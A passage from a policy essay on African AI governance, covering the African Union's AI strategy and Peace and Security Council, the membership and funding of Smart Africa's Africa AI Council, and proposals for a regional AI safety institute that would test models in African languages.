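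Neighbouring countries could also share an institute. In November 2026 the East African Community had a draft AI strategy before its ministers (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). Several members use Swahili, so Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could jointly pay for one set of Swahili tests and share the results. They would have fewer disagreements to settle than 54 governments, and could probably begin sooner.

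### What the African Union has done

The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) treats AI mainly as a means of development but also calls for safeguards. One of its 15 action areas covers technical standards for safety and security. In that area, it calls on governments to write flexible rules for advanced systems, and proposes an annual conference on AI safety and an expert group on peace and security.

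The expert group exists and has five members, one for each of the AU's regions, with a term from 2024 to 2028, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*. Segun and his co-authors were still asking for the annual conference a year after the strategy proposed it.

The Peace and Security Council, which handles conflicts, has discussed AI's risks more seriously than any other AU body. Its first meeting on AI, in June 2024, was mostly enthusiastic. In *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026), Dersso and Habu, two analysts at the research group Amani Africa, describe its third, in April 2026, as the start of a more realistic approach. They still think it paid too little attention to autonomous weapons, lost jobs and police use of facial recognition. They also warn that different parts of the AU are running separate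 AI initiatives that might not fit together.

The decisions in the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) are mostly requests. The Council asked the AU Commission to speed up work on a common African position on AI and an African fund for AI, and to "explore" a centre of excellence. The centre would do research, coordinate policy and train people, and the fund would pay for infrastructure and start-ups. The communiqué does not assign model testing to either. Cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations and weaponised AI are among the concerns it lists, but not loss of control, which Ramaphosa raised at BRICS five months later.

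In February 2026, the African Union's heads of state chose Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as their champion for AI. He worries about falling behind, so he may do a great deal to get AI into hospitals and schools, but people who want an African safety institute should probably look for another champion as well.

### Whose council it is

The Africa AI Council belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 governments with its own board, which Kagame chairs. People often describe the Council as the AU's, and the AU Commission did help to choose its members. Smart Africa announced the Council in February 2025 and planned to present it that April, according to CIO Africa's *Africa AI Council Launches to Drive Continent's AI Innovation*. The members' names did not come out until November.

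allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release, lists all 15. Seven are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include the AI researcher Vukosi Marivate, the director of an African languages project, the head of a Tunisian technology publication, and senior staff of Microsoft, Google, Orange and the Gates Foundation. More than 400 people had applied. Going by their job titles, none of the 15 works mainly on AI safety.

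The Council's working groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. Wiaterek and colleagues had urged the Council to start immediately with a group on safety and security, which could have advised governments and represented Africa abroad. The governance group could still do that work. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective, which will bring in experts for short projects on questions that the working groups choose, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). Deciding which Swahili tests a hospital should require before buying a chatbot would suit such a project. Smart Africa hasn't given dates for the first projects or explained how it will choose participants.

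### Whether Africa can speak with one voice

The Peace and Security Council wants a "common and influential African voice" on AI, but African officials disagree about which dangers matter. At the February roundtable, Thigo accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI, but argued that the real existential threats to Africa were to democracy, social harmony and people's control over their own lives. Ramaphosa listed systems that humans can't control among the dangers, while Abiy is more worried about Africa's "slumber". A position that satisfied all three would probably be too vague to have much influence.

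African governments can still agree on narrower demands. Ramaphosa, Thigo and Abiy could all ask for tests in more African languages or early access to other countries' test results. South Africa and its allies succeeded at Doha in 2001 with a specific demand about medicines, without needing to agree on a philosophy of trade. Where countries disagree, it would be more honest to present several positions at the next Global Dialogue, in New York, than to hide the disagreement in a single text.

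Governments may also be poor representatives of the people AI harms. Zimbabwe's technology minister sits on the Africa AI Council, while activists in Bulawayo fear what her government will do with facial recognition. Kenya's government represents Africa in the network of safety institutes, but Gathimba accused it of siding with Meta in court for the sake of outsourcing jobs. A former content moderator in Nairobi might reasonably want a different representative.

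Orembo would give civil society groups a formal role in a regional institute, because they often hear about harm long before it appears in an official report. This would help, although these groups aren't elected. Gaffley thinks many South Africans know too little about AI to define what they want from it, so anyone who claims to speak for them is partly guessing. Unions and patients' associations have a better claim to speak for people than most groups, since their members can vote their leaders out. The institute could give them seats on its board and the right to demand an investigation.

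### Who pays, and who can test

According to CIO Africa, the Gates Foundation provided start-up money for the Africa AI Council's strategic plan through the Kenyan firm Qhala. One of the foundation's directors now sits on the Council, as do employees of Google and Microsoft. Segun and his co-authors describe themselves as researchers and practitioners from Africa, but one of them works for the International Development Research Centre, which the Canadian government funds. *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a four-year project by African and European organisations to get African values into global AI rules.

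Canada has no obvious financial interest in whether Africa gets a safety institute. The company seats on the Council are more worrying. Its members will advise governments on rules for data, infrastructure and markets, and Google and Microsoft sell many services that those rules will affect. The companies do know things that ministers need to know, but the Council could hear from them as witnesses, or at least make them leave the room when it discusses their products.

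Funding the regional institute in the invented example would cost African governments an average of about $170,000 a year each, less than many ministries spend on travel. If governments won't pay this, foreign funders are not the main reason African safety research has a foreign agenda.

Some critics doubt that any of these seats will matter while Africa lacks the means to check what companies say. The Institute for Security Studies reports that some experts accuse the AU of trying to regulate technology that Africa doesn't own. It puts Africa's infrastructure needs at $130 billion to $170 billion a year, against current investment of about $80 billion. Orembo says that countries unable to test imported systems have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Without test results of their own, delegates who warn that a model may be unsafe in Yoruba are easy to ignore.

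Countries can regulate technology they don't own, as they do with imported medicines, but they need inspectors. Orembo is right that a seat is worth little without them. Kenya joined the network of AI safety institutes without having an institute of its own, and its participants have since learned methods from joint tests that they could teach others. A seat can therefore help a country build the capacity it lacks, if the country sends engineers as well as diplomats and still employs those engineers a few years later.

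The capacity to test AI systems is also useful without a seat at summits, since researchers need no invitation to run tests like those Azime and colleagues ran in ten African languages. African delegates could take such results to New York and ask for a specific measure, such as a rule that developers publish safety scores for every language they advertise.
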